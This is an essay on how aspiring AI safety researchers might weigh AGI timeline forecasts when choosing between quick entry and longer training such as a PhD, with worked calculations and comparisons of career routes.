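Plans for early dates are also easier to change. A researcher who prepares for 2029 and sees that AI is progressing slowly can still retrain, but one who prepares for 2040 may learn she was wrong only when AGI arrives. Delaney makes an exception for projects that take many years and can't be rushed at the end, such as building a community. Developing research taste is probably another such project. If becoming a research lead takes five years, someone who waits until 2032 to start can't be ready if AGI arrives in 2036.

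### Reasons to favour later dates

Many people in AI safety are early in their careers and will have more influence in ten years. In a later comment, Todd agreed that many of them should be building leverage for the 2030s, even at some risk of being too late. He thought investing in skills and reputation, or in an organisation or movement, could make someone about ten times as influential. That gain would offset even his highest estimate of the loss from waiting ten years. Someone who expects training to make her only twice as useful has much less reason to wait.

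Some work also has to happen in sequence. Todd wrote that 100 people working for a year won't achieve nearly as much as ten people working for ten years. He gave this as a reason for urgency, while Delaney lists it as a reason to focus on later dates. Both are right, because such work has to start early but is useful only if there is time to finish it.

Money and staff can grow as well. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, puts the past growth of the effective altruism community at 10–25% a year. (Effective altruists try to find the most effective ways of doing good, and many work on AI risk.) If that growth continued for 15 years, the community would have between 4 and 28 times its present resources. A newcomer would gain from better funding and more mentors, but she would be a smaller part of the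 effort.

Delaney thinks the arguments for early dates are a bit stronger, and suggests planning for roughly the 30th percentile. This is the date by which a person thinks AI has a 30% chance of arriving, which is around 2033 on Ord's forecast and early 2029 on Kokotajlo's older one. Five years of training starting in January 2027 would finish before the first date but not the second. Delaney calls the rule very simplistic, and says that in theory people should weigh every date.

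Even modest differences in leverage can matter as much as the forecast. *Timelines to what?* (tlevin, 2026), the source of the master's degree example in Multiplier, treats work as three times as valuable if AI's most important decisions come before 2029, and a third as valuable if they come after 2036. These weights raise Greenblatt's 15% for decisions before 2029 to 44%, and lower his 40% for decisions after 2036 to 13%. The weights come from a 2024 survey that asked a slightly different question.

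### Forethought's three dates

Taylor and MacAskill compare short, medium and long timelines, in which AI fully automates AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies would very likely do this first, and progress would then speed up sharply. Safety organisations would have more money than they could spend well. By 2035 a Chinese developer might be in the lead, and governments would have had years to get used to AI. By 2045 China and the United States would be about equally likely to lead, and AI would probably improve more slowly after automating research.

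The two authors distinguish between reducing the risk that AI systems seize control from humanity and making the future better if they don't. The value of preventing a takeover depends partly on how good the future would be without one, which the authors argue people usually leave out when they compare timelines.

Taylor and MacAskill each estimated it by multiplying four probabilities. Each row in the table assumes that neither AI takeover nor any of the failures in the rows above has happened. Each cell gives Taylor's figure first and MacAskill's second.

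| Chance of | By 2027 | By 2035 | By 2045 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Avoiding a world run by fewer than 20 people | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or pandemics | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Giving power to enough people with good values | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of moral reflection or bargaining | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
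| All four, as the authors give it | 21% / 4.4% | 27% / 6.8% | 14% / 4.3% |

By Taylor's estimates, the future is worth 29% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, and by MacAskill's it is worth 54% more, so the range is roughly 30–50%. The 2027 scenario does worse mainly because a small group is more likely to seize power when AI improves very fast, and the 2045 scenario mainly because authoritarian governments, above all China's, are likely to have more influence. Taylor's four figures for 2045 multiply to almost 16%, not 14%, so her estimate of how much better 2035 is than 2045 should fall from 93% to about 75%. This doesn't affect the comparison between 2035 and 2027.

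Taylor and MacAskill put little trust in the ranking. They say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put 2027 first. But if their estimates are roughly right, someone who could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should focus on the 2027 scenario only if she could reduce the risk there by about 1.3 to 1.5 points. This comparison leaves aside how likely each scenario is.

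They find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once meet this condition. Funders probably don't, because it is hard to spend billions of dollars well quickly, so the note suggests they focus on the 2035 scenario. It tentatively recommends the 2045 scenario for people trying to improve the future in other ways, because humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover in that scenario.

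A beginner almost certainly doesn't meet the condition. Suppose a good programmer starts learning in January 2027 and can do useful work after six months. She would have half a year to contribute before the end of 2027, compared with eight and a half years before the end of 2035. Planning for the 2027 scenario would be better only if each year of her work reduced the risk 22 to 26 times as much as it would in the 2035 scenario. If she needed twelve months to become useful, she would contribute nothing before 2028.

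The note doesn't estimate the value of the years in between, though, so this isn't an argument for a long training. If AI automates research at the end of 2030, the same programmer could contribute for three and a half years while the field is still fairly small. A learner probably has the most leverage in the earliest scenarios she can be ready for. In *Your Biggest Lever*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Todd similarly suggests that people ask when their own impact will peak. He thinks people still have time to invest in themselves under all but the most extreme short timelines.

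### Why learning comes before direct work

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord considered when people should do different kinds of work on dangers that could destroy humanity or its future. He argued that people see the distant future less clearly than the near future, so someone who spends ten years on a distant danger may later find that another danger mattered more, or that others would have done the work anyway. He thought research on a specific risk could easily be worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as it would be later.

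Learning is more useful early, because someone who takes a degree sooner has more years to use it. The value of general skills also depends less on predicting which problems will matter, since people can apply them to whichever ones do. Ord therefore placed education early, along with building a movement and checking its direction. He expected specialist technical work to become the best career advice only later.

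Ord assumed in his essay that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away, because surveyed experts gave medians of 2040 to 2050 for human-level AI. If his present median of 2038 is right, half the time between the essay and that date has already passed. The field should have moved some way towards direct work since the essay. A newcomer still has to learn before she can do such work, and she can't work out from Ord's argument how many of the remaining years to spend learning.

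In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) largely accepted Ord's order but argued that uncertainty about when AI will arrive justified doing more direct work immediately. Only people working now can reduce a risk that arrives early, whereas many others will be able to work on a later one. His model compared AI arriving by 2035 with AI arriving in the 50 years after that.

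In the model, nobody knows how hard the safety problem is, so each doubling of the total work adds about the same chance of solving it. An extra hour is then worth half as much if twice as many people are working on the problem. The value of an hour spent on early AI, relative to an hour spent on later AI, is

(p₁ / p₂) × (n₁ / n₂) × (r₂ / r₁),

where 1 stands for early AI and 2 for later AI, p is the probability of the scenario, n is how relevant today's work would be to it, and r is the total work it will receive. Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to estimate the three ratios. Their median answers were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which makes work on early AI about 3.3 times as valuable.

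Cotton-Barratt then tried the opposite assumption, that work done now attracts more work later and the field keeps growing exponentially. In this version, a single ratio replaces the last two. It compares how much work each problem had already received, and its median estimate was 3. The result is 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on later AI about one and a half times as valuable. The estimates varied so much that using a different researcher's numbers could reverse the conclusion. He thought the truth lay between the two versions, and weakly favoured more work on early AI.

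An experienced researcher's next project is mostly direct work, as in the first version, while a beginner's next year mostly increases the work she can do later, which is closer to the second. So both theory and the Forethought note give experienced people more reason than beginners to focus on early dates.

A beginner who cares about later dates also has a reason to prefer general skill to a speciality chosen for the 2040s. tlevin points out two disadvantages of research aimed at a distant scenario: more people will be working on the problem by then, and the researcher has to guess what AI development will look like. The value of a degree depends less on guessing correctly.

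### How a field can divide the work

People with the same forecast should therefore make different choices. Delaney thinks staff at leading AI companies and in key government jobs should focus more on very short timelines, and high school students on longer ones. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord says the field as a whole should prepare for every plausible date, but individuals can specialise. Someone who could rise to a senior position over ten years shouldn't give up that path because AI might arrive first.

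In his 2023 comment, Todd suggested that if AI is equally likely to arrive within ten years, over a medium period or later still, the best way for a field to divide its people among those scenarios might be roughly 70%, 15% and 15%. He offered this split as an illustration and said the effects behind it were hard to measure.

Cotton-Barratt's assumption about doubling gives one way to check the split. It implies that if three scenarios are equally likely and equally important, a field does best when each ends up with the same total amount of work. Suppose 100 people are choosing now, and newcomers will later add 55 people's worth of work to each of the two later scenarios. A split of 70, 15 and 15 then gives every scenario a total of 70. Without newcomers, the best split would be equal thirds. If newcomers will add 100 people's worth or more to each later scenario, the best split puts everyone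 choosing now on the early one.

This calculation doesn't justify putting almost everyone on early AI, even though a field growing by 40% a year doubles in about two years. People who join in 2032 will lack the experience to supervise in place of people who started training in 2027. Through interviews, Teichman already found a shortage of senior researchers in late 2025, and it will probably get worse in the 2030s if the field tells every newcomer to skip long training.

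Leverage also changes as people act on estimates of it. If every researcher hears that work on early-AI scenarios is three times as valuable and moves to it, those scenarios become crowded and the later ones neglected. An estimate that is right for the next person who chooses may therefore be wrong for the thousand after that. To use it well, researchers would need to know how many others are working on each scenario. There seems to be no good count, though Delaney suggests making one. Ord, in his essay for Forethought, suspects that the AI safety community is neglecting projects that take five years or more, while tlevin isn't sure that the present mix is far wrong.

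Lawsen doubts that it usually makes sense to decide centrally what share of the community should do each kind of work. Tristan Cook, the reader who wanted a higher bar for PhDs, thinks the community should at least estimate how many it needs. People can avoid some of the crowding without a central plan if they consider their own career stage. Experienced researchers would then concentrate on the next few years, while students who would make good research leads could train for the 2030s. The students could still all pick the same speciality, so a student should ask the people who hire and supervise researchers what they expect to be short of when she finishes.

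## Working out the answer with numbers

Even if employers expect to be short of research leads in 2032, a student starting now has to judge whether becoming one is worth five years. She can compare that plan with a quicker one by estimating what each would achieve in every future year and adding up the results. The value of a plan is

V = the sum over all years t of P(t) × u(t) × L(t),

where P(t) is the chance that the deadline has not come by year t, u(t) is how useful she would be that year, and L(t) is the leverage of work done that year. Suppose there is a 60% chance that people can still influence the outcome in 2032, that she would then be three times as useful as a new engineer, and that work in 2032 matters half as much as work in 2027. That year adds 0.6 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.9 to the value of her plan.

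Her forecast of the deadline sets P(t). u(t) depends on how fast she learns and how soon her techniques go out of date, and L(t) depends partly on how many other people are working on the problem. Two people with the same forecast can therefore get opposite answers.

P(t) has to describe the skill she plans to use, because AI may take over coding years before it takes over choosing questions. Current-ML skill is also more likely to still apply if the deadline comes early. To allow for this, she can calculate the plan's value once for an early deadline and once for a late one, then weight each result by the probability of that deadline.

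### Learning with less time to use it

Economists have studied a similar problem since the 1960s. In *The Production of Human Capital and the Life Cycle of Earnings*, Ben-Porath (1967) modelled a person who divides her time between earning and learning. Learning costs her some earnings now but raises what she can earn until she stops working, on a date she knows in advance. If a unit of skill earns 1 a year, the interest rate is r and skill fades at a rate d, then a unit gained with n working years left is worth

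(1 − e^(−(r + d)n)) / (r + d).

With no interest and skill fading at 5% a year, a unit of skill returns about 17.3 times its initial yearly return over 40 remaining years of work, but only 4.4 times over five. People should therefore learn most when they are young, and learn more if they expect a longer working life. Ben-Porath also showed that faster fading reduces learning in the same way as a higher interest rate.

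A researcher who wants to influence AI doesn't know when her deadline will come. If it arrives at a constant yearly rate h, then h is added to the other two rates, and a unit of skill is worth 1/(r + d + h). Ben-Porath treated skill as a single thing, but this formula can also compare a lasting skill with a perishable one. Suppose, as a guess, that general research competence fades at 5% a year and current-ML skill at 15%, with no interest. If h is 5%, which puts the median deadline about 14 years away, a unit of general competence is worth 10 and a unit of current-ML skill is worth 5. If h is 50%, which puts the median about 1.4 years away, they are worth about 1.8 and 1.5.

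When the deadline is close, how long a skill lasts hardly matters, so the learner should choose whichever skill she can learn faster or use better. When the deadline is distant, a lasting skill can be worth twice as much as a short-lived one. This supports the common rule even if both skills take equally long to learn.

People seem to invest less in skills when they expect less time to use them. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments*, studied families with Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disorder. Each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the mutation. Among people who started with this risk, the study found that those with the mutation completed less education and job training than those without it. The elasticity of college attendance with respect to life expectancy was about 1, so a 10% shorter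 life expectancy went with about 10% lower college attendance.

This is good evidence that a shorter horizon changes what people do, though the disease itself may interrupt some people's studies. It doesn't show that they cut back by the right amount, or which kinds of skill they gave up.

Students have reacted less clearly to AI. Gallup's *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers* (2026) found that 42% of American bachelor's students surveyed in October 2025 had given at least a fair amount of thought to changing their major because of AI. But *How Students and Recent Grads are Responding to the Rise of AI*, from the American economic think tank EIG, found no sign that students were avoiding the degrees most exposed to AI. One explanation it offers is that nobody yet knows how AI is affecting the job market. A student who has read some forecasts has much less certain information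 about her future than a person who tests positive for Huntington's.

### A quick plan and a slow plan

The numbers in this example are illustrative. In the quick plan, a good programmer studies machine learning for half a year and then produces one unit of useful work a year. In the slow plan, she trains broadly for five years, producing 0.3 units a year while training, and then produces m units a year. The example assumes that a unit of work is equally valuable in every year and that she never retires.

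The deadline arrives at a constant yearly rate h. The chance that it hasn't come after t years is e^(−ht), and the median is 0.69/h years away. Someone who produces one unit a year from time s onwards can expect to produce e^(−hs)/h units in total. The quick plan is therefore worth e^(−0.5h)/h, and the slow plan is worth

(0.3 × (1 − e^(−5h)) + m × e^(−5h)) / h.

The two plans tie when

e^(−0.5h) = 0.3 + (m − 0.3)e^(−5h).

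If h is 0.1, the median deadline is almost seven years away and the quick plan is worth 9.5 units. The slow plan is worth 19.4 if the training makes her three times as useful as the engineer, and 10.3 if it makes her one and a half times as useful.

The table shows how far away the median deadline has to be for the plans to tie. If her own median is later than that, the slow plan is better. Each row after the first changes one assumption.

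| Assumption | Tie if m = 3 | Tie if m = 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As described | 2.2 years | 5.5 years |
| She produces nothing during the slow training | 2.8 years | 7.7 years |
| The quick plan takes a year of study | 1.8 years | 4.5 years |
| The slow plan takes seven years | 3.2 years | 8.1 years |
| The engineer's output doubles after year five | 3.3 years | The quick plan always wins |
| Work after year five matters half as much | 3.3 years | 9.7 years |

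For someone who shares Greenblatt's view that there is a 50% chance of fully automated AI research by March 2031, the median is 4.2 years from January 2027. In every row, the slow plan is better if m is 3 and the quick plan is better if m is 1.5, so her choice depends mainly on how much the training would improve her work. Under the first row's assumptions, she would also lose more by choosing wrongly if m is 3, because the slow plan is then worth about 60% more than the quick one. If m is 1.5, the quick plan is worth only about 11% more.

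An extreme enough forecast settles the matter for most people. If the median forecast is one year away, the slow training would have to make her about 13 times as useful as the engineer. If it is 12 years away, close to Ord's median, 1.2 times would be enough.

The row in which the engineer's output doubles is easy to overlook because people tend to compare a trained researcher with a new engineer. After five years on a good team, the engineer will have improved too, perhaps a great deal. If the threefold advantage from training is only over a beginner, the advantage over an experienced engineer is much smaller.

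Nobody seems to have measured m. In an online discussion of PhDs, one researcher guessed that a PhD has about a 70% chance of improving a student's research taste if the adviser has good taste and time to share it, but only about a 20% chance if the adviser's taste and availability are unknown. The researcher suggested randomly assigning people who were undecided about offers from graduate schools, but said this would be slow.

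We can use those guesses to estimate m. Suppose that a PhD makes someone three times as useful as the engineer if it improves her taste, and equally useful if it doesn't. Her expected m is 2.4 with the good adviser and 1.4 without that information. The two options then tie at about 2.7 and 6.6 years respectively, so finding out about the adviser could matter as much as moving the median by four years.

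Lawsen did a simpler calculation in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, using an early 2023 forecast from the prediction site Metaculus. The forecast gave a 41% chance that AGI would come after January 2029, six years after the forecast, and a 9% chance that the question's conditions had already been met. If that 9% is excluded and work after AGI is worthless, a career delayed by six years keeps 41/91, or 45%, of its value. The delay is worthwhile if it makes the person slightly more than twice as effective.

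Lawsen warned against taking the forecast literally. His calculation also leaves out the research that students do during a PhD. If a student produces 30% as much research as she would in a job, and the yearly chance of the deadline arriving is constant, the factor by which the PhD must multiply her later output to break even falls from about 2.2 to 1.9.

His shortcut of multiplying a career's value by the chance of finishing in time is exact when the yearly chance of running out of time is constant and nobody retires. Under those conditions, a researcher who reaches year six can expect as many further years as she could at the start. If the yearly chance rises, or retirement is near, the shortcut understates how much value a delay loses.

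### When the yearly chance changes

Few forecasters believe that the yearly chance of AI arriving is constant, though assuming so simplifies the arithmetic. Todd and tlevin argued about this in the comments on tlevin (2022), *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research*. tlevin had guessed that starting a policy career a year late would reduce its lifetime impact by 10–20%, assuming that AI arrives in roughly 20 years and that the person gets about four promotions, each tripling their impact. Todd replied that this treats a median as a certainty, and that there is still a 50% chance that AI arrives after those 20 years, when the person would be most productive.

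Todd preferred to use a yearly chance. About 3.5% a year gives a 50% chance within 20 years, and about 6.5% a year gives a 50% chance within ten. He assumed a 5% yearly chance, with productivity growing by 30% a year until it reached 100 times its starting level. On those assumptions, a year's delay reduces lifetime impact by 6.6%, so the delay is worthwhile if it makes the person about 7% more productive or helps her find a path that is 7% better.

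Most of that 6.6% is the 5% chance that AI arrives during the delay. The rest probably comes from retirement, since the delay cuts one of the most productive years from the end of a career. A working life of 40 years gives almost the same figure.

tlevin accepted the correction but thought the constant 5% was too simple. In 2022 the conventional view was that the risk would stay low for about a decade and rise in the 2030s, so a constant rate undervalued work done before then. Todd tried 2% a year for ten years and 7% after that, and the cost of a year's delay rose only from about 7% to 8%.

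Todd told Qureshi (2026) in May that some of the people with the best forecasting records put the chance of automated AI research during 2026 at 10%. Jack Clark of Anthropic put it at 60% by the end of 2028. These figures come from different people, but together they imply that the yearly chance rises from 10% in 2026 to about a third in both 2027 and 2028. A constant 10% a year would give a total of only 27% by the end of 2028.

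Suppose this forecast is right, but if AI hasn't automated research by the end of 2028, the problem turns out to be harder than people thought and the yearly rate falls to 5%. The median deadline is then 1.7 years from January 2027. If m is 3, a constant rate with the same median would make the quick plan worth 2.0 units and the slow plan 1.6. With the falling rate, the quick plan is worth 9.8 and the slow plan 23.7.

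The answer reverses because there is a 44% chance of getting past 2028, after which she can expect another 20 years. Most of the value of both plans comes from those years. The slow plan would still be worth more unless work after year five mattered less than about a tenth as much as work before it. If the engineer's output doubled after year five, the quick plan would be worth 17.5. That is considerably closer to the slow plan's value, but still below it.

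So a student shouldn't put the median from a news report into the table without asking what the forecaster expects if the early date passes. Someone who thinks the yearly chance will stay at a third, or keep rising, has a strong reason to choose the quick plan. Someone with the same median who thinks AI will either arrive by 2028 or take decades may have a good reason to train.

Ord's essay for Forethought puts the middle 80% of the probability between 3 and 100 years away. This is a much wider range than the one from a constant rate with a median of 12 years, which runs from about 2 to 40 years. Under Ord's forecast, a slow plan is therefore more likely to finish in time and has more years left afterwards, although one career is too short to use them all.

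### One student's sum

A first-year university student posted a similar comparison online in 2026. The options were to learn machine learning at full speed and contribute to AI safety as soon as possible, or to stay at university, build foundations and perhaps help the field grow. The student treated short and medium timelines as equally likely.

| | Short timelines | Medium timelines | Expected value at 50/50 |
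| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learn ML quickly | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Build foundations | 0 | 50 | 25 |

The student calculated that foundations would still be the better choice with an 80% chance of short timelines, and that the quick path would become better only at about 91%. The arithmetic is right. If p is the chance of short timelines, the two paths tie when 5p + 2(1 − p) = 50(1 − p), which gives p = 48/53, or 90.6%. The student thought that anyone that confident about something so uncertain should worry.

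But the 91% depends almost entirely on the 50. If we replace the 50 with x, the paths tie at p = (x − 2)/(x + 3), which is 78% when x is 20 and 62% when x is 10. At the student's own 50% chance of short timelines, foundations is the better path only if x is more than 7.

If x is 50, building foundations makes someone 25 times as effective as the quick path does in the medium-timelines world. Todd estimated that investing in skills, reputation or an organisation gives about a tenfold gain, which would make x 20. If the training only triples her effectiveness, as the commenter on PhDs supposed, x is 6 and the two paths tie at 44%, so the quick path wins at even odds.

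The other numbers matter much less as long as x is 50. The quick path's 2 under medium timelines looks low, because it implies that the quick path achieves less when there is more time. The student explained that someone who rushed would use up her money and energy without building deep foundations. Raising the 2 to 5 moves the tie only from 91% to 90%. If foundations were worth 1 instead of 0 under short timelines, the tie would move to 92%.

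The student said that the numbers were made up and that readers should use their own. The student concluded that people should bet on the world where they have the most leverage rather than the most likely one. This goes slightly further than the calculation supports, because the higher-leverage world is the better bet here only because its leverage is large enough to outweigh its lower probability.

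A reader of the post objected that it neglected motivation. In the reader's experience, people who had made a real impact were drawn to their fields rather than choosing them by calculation. The general sum can allow for this through u(t). If a student expects to lose interest two years into a five-year training, she should use a lower estimate of her output or of her chance of finishing.

### One plan for each date

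In *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines*, Ryan Kidd, a co-director of MATS, suggested that newcomers write down how likely they think AGI is in 2027, 2032 and 2042, then the plan they would follow for each date if they were certain of it. They would then estimate how much each plan would reduce the chance of catastrophe, multiply that by the probability of its date, and work towards the plan with the highest result.

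People using the procedure estimate how likely a date is separately from how much they could do about it. Kidd devised it because he saw many newcomers adopt short timelines and drop everything for urgent projects, though they might lack the experience to contribute much.

The rule is flawed because it scores each plan only for the date it was designed for. A plan made for 2032 may also be useful if AGI arrives in 2027 or 2042, but the rule leaves out that value. Suppose a researcher gives the three dates probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, and her plans would have the following effects.

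| Plan made for | Effect if 2027 | Effect if 2032 | Effect if 2042 | Kidd's score | Full sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 × 10 = 4.0 | 4.6 |
| 2032 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 | 7.5 |
| 2042 | 0 | 4 | 14 | 0.3 × 14 = 4.2 | 5.4 |

Kidd's rule ranks the plan for 2042 first and the plan for 2032 last. The full sum, which multiplies every effect by its probability, ranks the plan for 2032 first by a wide margin. That plan does reasonably well in both 2027 and 2042, though it isn't the best for either. If 2032 and 2042 stay equally likely, it remains the best of the three for any chance of 2027 between about 8% and 65%.

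The numbers in the table are invented to show the problem. If each plan were useless outside its own scenario, Kidd's rule would give the right answer. The rule also needs only three estimates of impact, while the full sum needs nine, and a beginner can hardly estimate three. But the six extra estimates can be rough. Asking what the 2042 plan would achieve if AGI came in 2027 would be enough to find the zero in the table.

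Kidd partly anticipated this. He called his rule "~argmax" because he wanted people to consider blending their plans, and he noted that some urgent projects would also prepare people for longer timelines. He suggested that people who dislike risk might choose a plan with some effect in all three cases. In the example, however, even someone indifferent to risk would prefer the plan for 2032, because it has the highest expected value.

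Several readers doubted the numbers people would put into the rule. One had often heard aspiring researchers say they would do a PhD because they would have no impact under short timelines. This reader thought they underestimated what they could do, especially in governance or public outreach, and trusted reports on timelines too much. If they entered 0 for everything before 2032, the rule would only confirm the choice they had already made. Another reader wanted people to estimate how crowded the field would become, since one researcher among 300 seems more useful than one among 1,500.

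The same reader who criticised the PhD plans pointed out that people's timelines had kept getting shorter, and advised planners to allow for further shortening. Kidd thought people should expect their forecasts to change, but not in a predictable direction. Both views can be right. Someone who is confident that next year she will forecast an earlier date should adopt that date now and use it in the calculation.

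Another reader, who put most of their probability within the next five years, objected that 2027, 2032 and 2042 would mislead people with similar views, and suggested 2024, 2026 and 2028 instead. Kidd agreed that people could choose other years. Someone deciding in late 2026 should use dates before and after the year in which each plan would start to produce results, because a date only helps her choose if one plan would have done better than the other by then.

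Suppose a researcher could have eight times as much impact under long timelines but thinks short ones are seven times as likely. Under the rule, she should plan for long timelines, by a margin of 8 to 7. The reader who raised this case thought she could become less effective if she worked every day as if something she considered unlikely were true. With so narrow a margin, a small loss of motivation would be enough to reverse the result.

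Others objected to counting only one person's impact. Kidd had asked readers what would happen if everyone followed his rule, and one reader replied that too many people would do PhDs. That reader expected the field to produce less safety research in the meantime, though probably less bad research too, and thought academic papers might attract more ML researchers. Another said that explaining why a project failed might help 100 other groups, so the best choice for the field could be work that looks unimpressive on an individual's record.

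The most fundamental objection is that the rule ignores what a person would learn by following a plan. Someone who imagines being certain that AGI will arrive in 2032 has no reason to choose a plan that would give her evidence about the date, or about how much she could achieve if AGI came in 2027 or 2042 instead. Kidd advised people to revisit their plans often, but the reader replied that this doesn't help much if their current plan produces little new evidence.

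If the person knew the date before choosing, she would always follow the plan that matches it, and by the table above her expected impact would be 4.0 + 2.7 + 4.2 = 10.9, compared with 7.5 without that knowledge. Nobody will have this certainty in time, so any real evidence about the date is worth less than the difference of 3.4. Evidence about her own ability could be worth more, because it might change the numbers in every column.

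One reader tried to calculate how long to explore before committing to a problem. The reader's median estimate was that AGI that could kill everyone was 15 years away. The reader applied a well-known rule for choosing among a series of options, which is to spend about 37% of the time looking before settling on one. That allowed five or six years of exploring. Counting four years of earlier software engineering as exploring left about three years, and counting a computer science degree too left less than one.

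## Choosing a route and knowing when to leave it

A learner can start training before she has finished exploring. Ten weeks in a research programme or the first year of a PhD will teach her a good deal about what suits her, and she can leave if she dislikes it. How much she loses by leaving depends on the route. Most people choose among a PhD, a research fellowship (a short programme such as MATS), an engineering job at an AI lab, and studying on their own.

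### Comparing the routes

| | PhD | Research fellowship | Engineering job at a laboratory | Independent study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | Three to seven years, after a wait of up to a year | Usually a few months | Open-ended | Five to eleven months for a full curriculum at 30 hours a week |
| Useful output while training | Some from the first or second year, if the topic is relevant | One small project | From the first months, on other people's projects | Little |
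| Skill it mostly builds | General research competence, above all taste | Some of both | Current-ML skill | The basics of current-ML skill |
| Access to leading models | As a paying customer, plus open models | Depends on the mentor's organisation | Best, sometimes including unreleased models | As a paying customer, plus open models |
| Cost of leaving | No degree, and perhaps an upset adviser | Almost none | The salary | None |

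For someone who mainly wants to work on current models, the engineering job looks best, but it is hard to get. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, by someone who started a PhD on AI safety in Germany and quit, concedes that mid-to-high-tier PhD programmes are often easier to get into at first than AI companies or safety organisations; the programmes are still competitive. A commenter on *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, a post from late 2024, put the acceptance rate at Britain's doctoral training centres in AI at about 10%. Ten applications at that rate would give a 65% chance of at least one offer if the decisions were independent, but they are correlated, because strong applicants tend to get several offers and weak ones none.

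Limited access to computing power narrows what a PhD student can study, but less than many applicants fear. The German student called it a "medium-sized deal". Academics can show that an idea works on a small model, then hope that a company tries it on a large one. Studying interpretability, attacking models and designing new tests need less computing power, and even light fine-tuning of leading models is affordable. Still, the student regularly dropped ideas for experiments because they seemed to need too much computing power.

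A fellowship has a set end date, so nobody has to decide to quit. But according to the post on applying to PhDs, many people finish MATS or a similar programme with no concrete plan. Some drift into independent research, which Gleave and colleagues think is a poor way for most people to learn research, because they work alone and find out slowly whether their ideas are any good. They think most people need at least about an hour with a mentor every other week, and that comments on a document every three months are no substitute. Working alone is less of a problem in fields such as mechanistic interpretability, where researchers can test ideas quickly.

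### The dispute over PhDs

Gleave and colleagues think a PhD should be the default for people who want to become research leads. Their reason is that the alternatives are usually worse, not that a PhD is good training in absolute terms. Managers at industry laboratories often decide what the team will study, so engineers get little practice exploring their own ideas. Safety non-profits often have fixed agendas too, and many of their staff are too junior to mentor well. A PhD student usually has three to five years of funding, enough to try two or more ambitious agendas, and an adviser whose own reputation benefits from the student's success.

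One commenter objected that many PhDs teach bad methods, reward writing that sounds clever instead of clear, and sometimes encourage fraud. The commenter thought almost any other job would be better preparation for research than a PhD without an honest and capable adviser. Gleave agreed that students should avoid dishonest or incapable advisers, but he thought even an ordinary PhD drills in habits such as comparing a method with a baseline, repeating runs and reporting uncertainty. He often found these habits missing from safety research by people who had neither a PhD nor a close mentor. He had also seen plenty of students with flawed advisers turn out fine, though he admitted that universities may have picked good people to begin with.

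*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* agrees that a PhD can build research taste, but doubts that most students get much guidance, since they often work alone for months, see their supervisor perhaps once a week, and may be working outside the supervisor's area. Weekly meetings are more frequent than Gleave's minimum, so the two sides disagree more about who the supervisor is than about how much time the student gets with them. Gleave is thinking of professors in top departments. The German student is less sure that the criticisms apply elsewhere.

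An applicant with an offer can find out which description fits it. Gleave and colleagues suggest asking how good the supervisor is as a researcher and as a mentor, how interested the supervisor is in AI safety, and how much freedom students have to choose their projects. Current students can answer most of these questions. Freedom to choose matters because some professors hire a student for a project they already have a grant for, which removes much of the reason to do a PhD.

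Both sides accept that doctoral students get little help in judging whether a result matters. Gleave and colleagues say a PhD trains people to predict how a project will turn out, but barely trains them to predict whether the result will make AI safer. The German student saw academics invent a problem, persuade themselves it was important and spend years on it, while people inside companies hear about urgent problems at once. An internship at a laboratory or safety organisation during the PhD would give students some of this help.

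The other complaint is lock-in, since three to seven years is a long time for someone who expects transformative AI soon. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* answers that a student can leave if something better comes up, though leaving may upset her adviser and make professors warier of the next applicant interested in safety. The German student had resolved before starting to reassess the PhD and leave if it was no longer right, and did leave. By then the student was unhappy and unproductive, and no longer believed the work would have an effect. But the same author knows students who should quit and don't, because quitting feels like failure. People are locked into a PhD mostly by their own reluctance to leave, so a resolution like the German student's is worth making before starting.

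Alex Lawsen, who thinks fit matters more than timelines, also believes that people overestimate the drawbacks of a PhD. He thinks it is usually closer to a first research job than to more school, although American programmes often begin with a year or two of classes. He pointed to Collin Burns, who had produced a notable AI paper by the second year of his PhD. This argument is good for a student whose thesis is about AI safety, but weak for one who spends five years on something unrelated.

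Tristan Cook, the reader who wanted a higher bar for PhDs, replied that Lawsen hadn't shown that timelines matter little, and that advisers should tell people how their advice would change with the forecast. He worried that the post would nudge more people into PhDs. Lawsen had already conceded that many careers don't require a PhD, and that starting one before checking whether you can go straight into the work looks like a mistake.

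Applying is a much smaller commitment than enrolling. The post on applications estimates that they take a few days to a few weeks of work, plus fees of around $80 each. Many deadlines fall in mid-December for a start the following September. Someone who applies in December 2026 can wait until September 2027 to decide, with nine more months of evidence about AI and her other options. She should tell the prospective adviser that she may not come.

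### If AGI is three years away

The argument about PhDs resumed in 2026 over a conversation with a graduate student. The student said that AGI was about three years away, then described a plan to finish a PhD in two years, take a postdoc and apply for faculty jobs. In *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days* (2025), Jascha Sohl-Dickstein recalls this conversation as the reason for his talk. Sohl-Dickstein, an Anthropic scientist known for originating diffusion models, which are widely used to generate images, thinks people who believe in AGI when they chat over beers shouldn't ignore it when they plan their lives.

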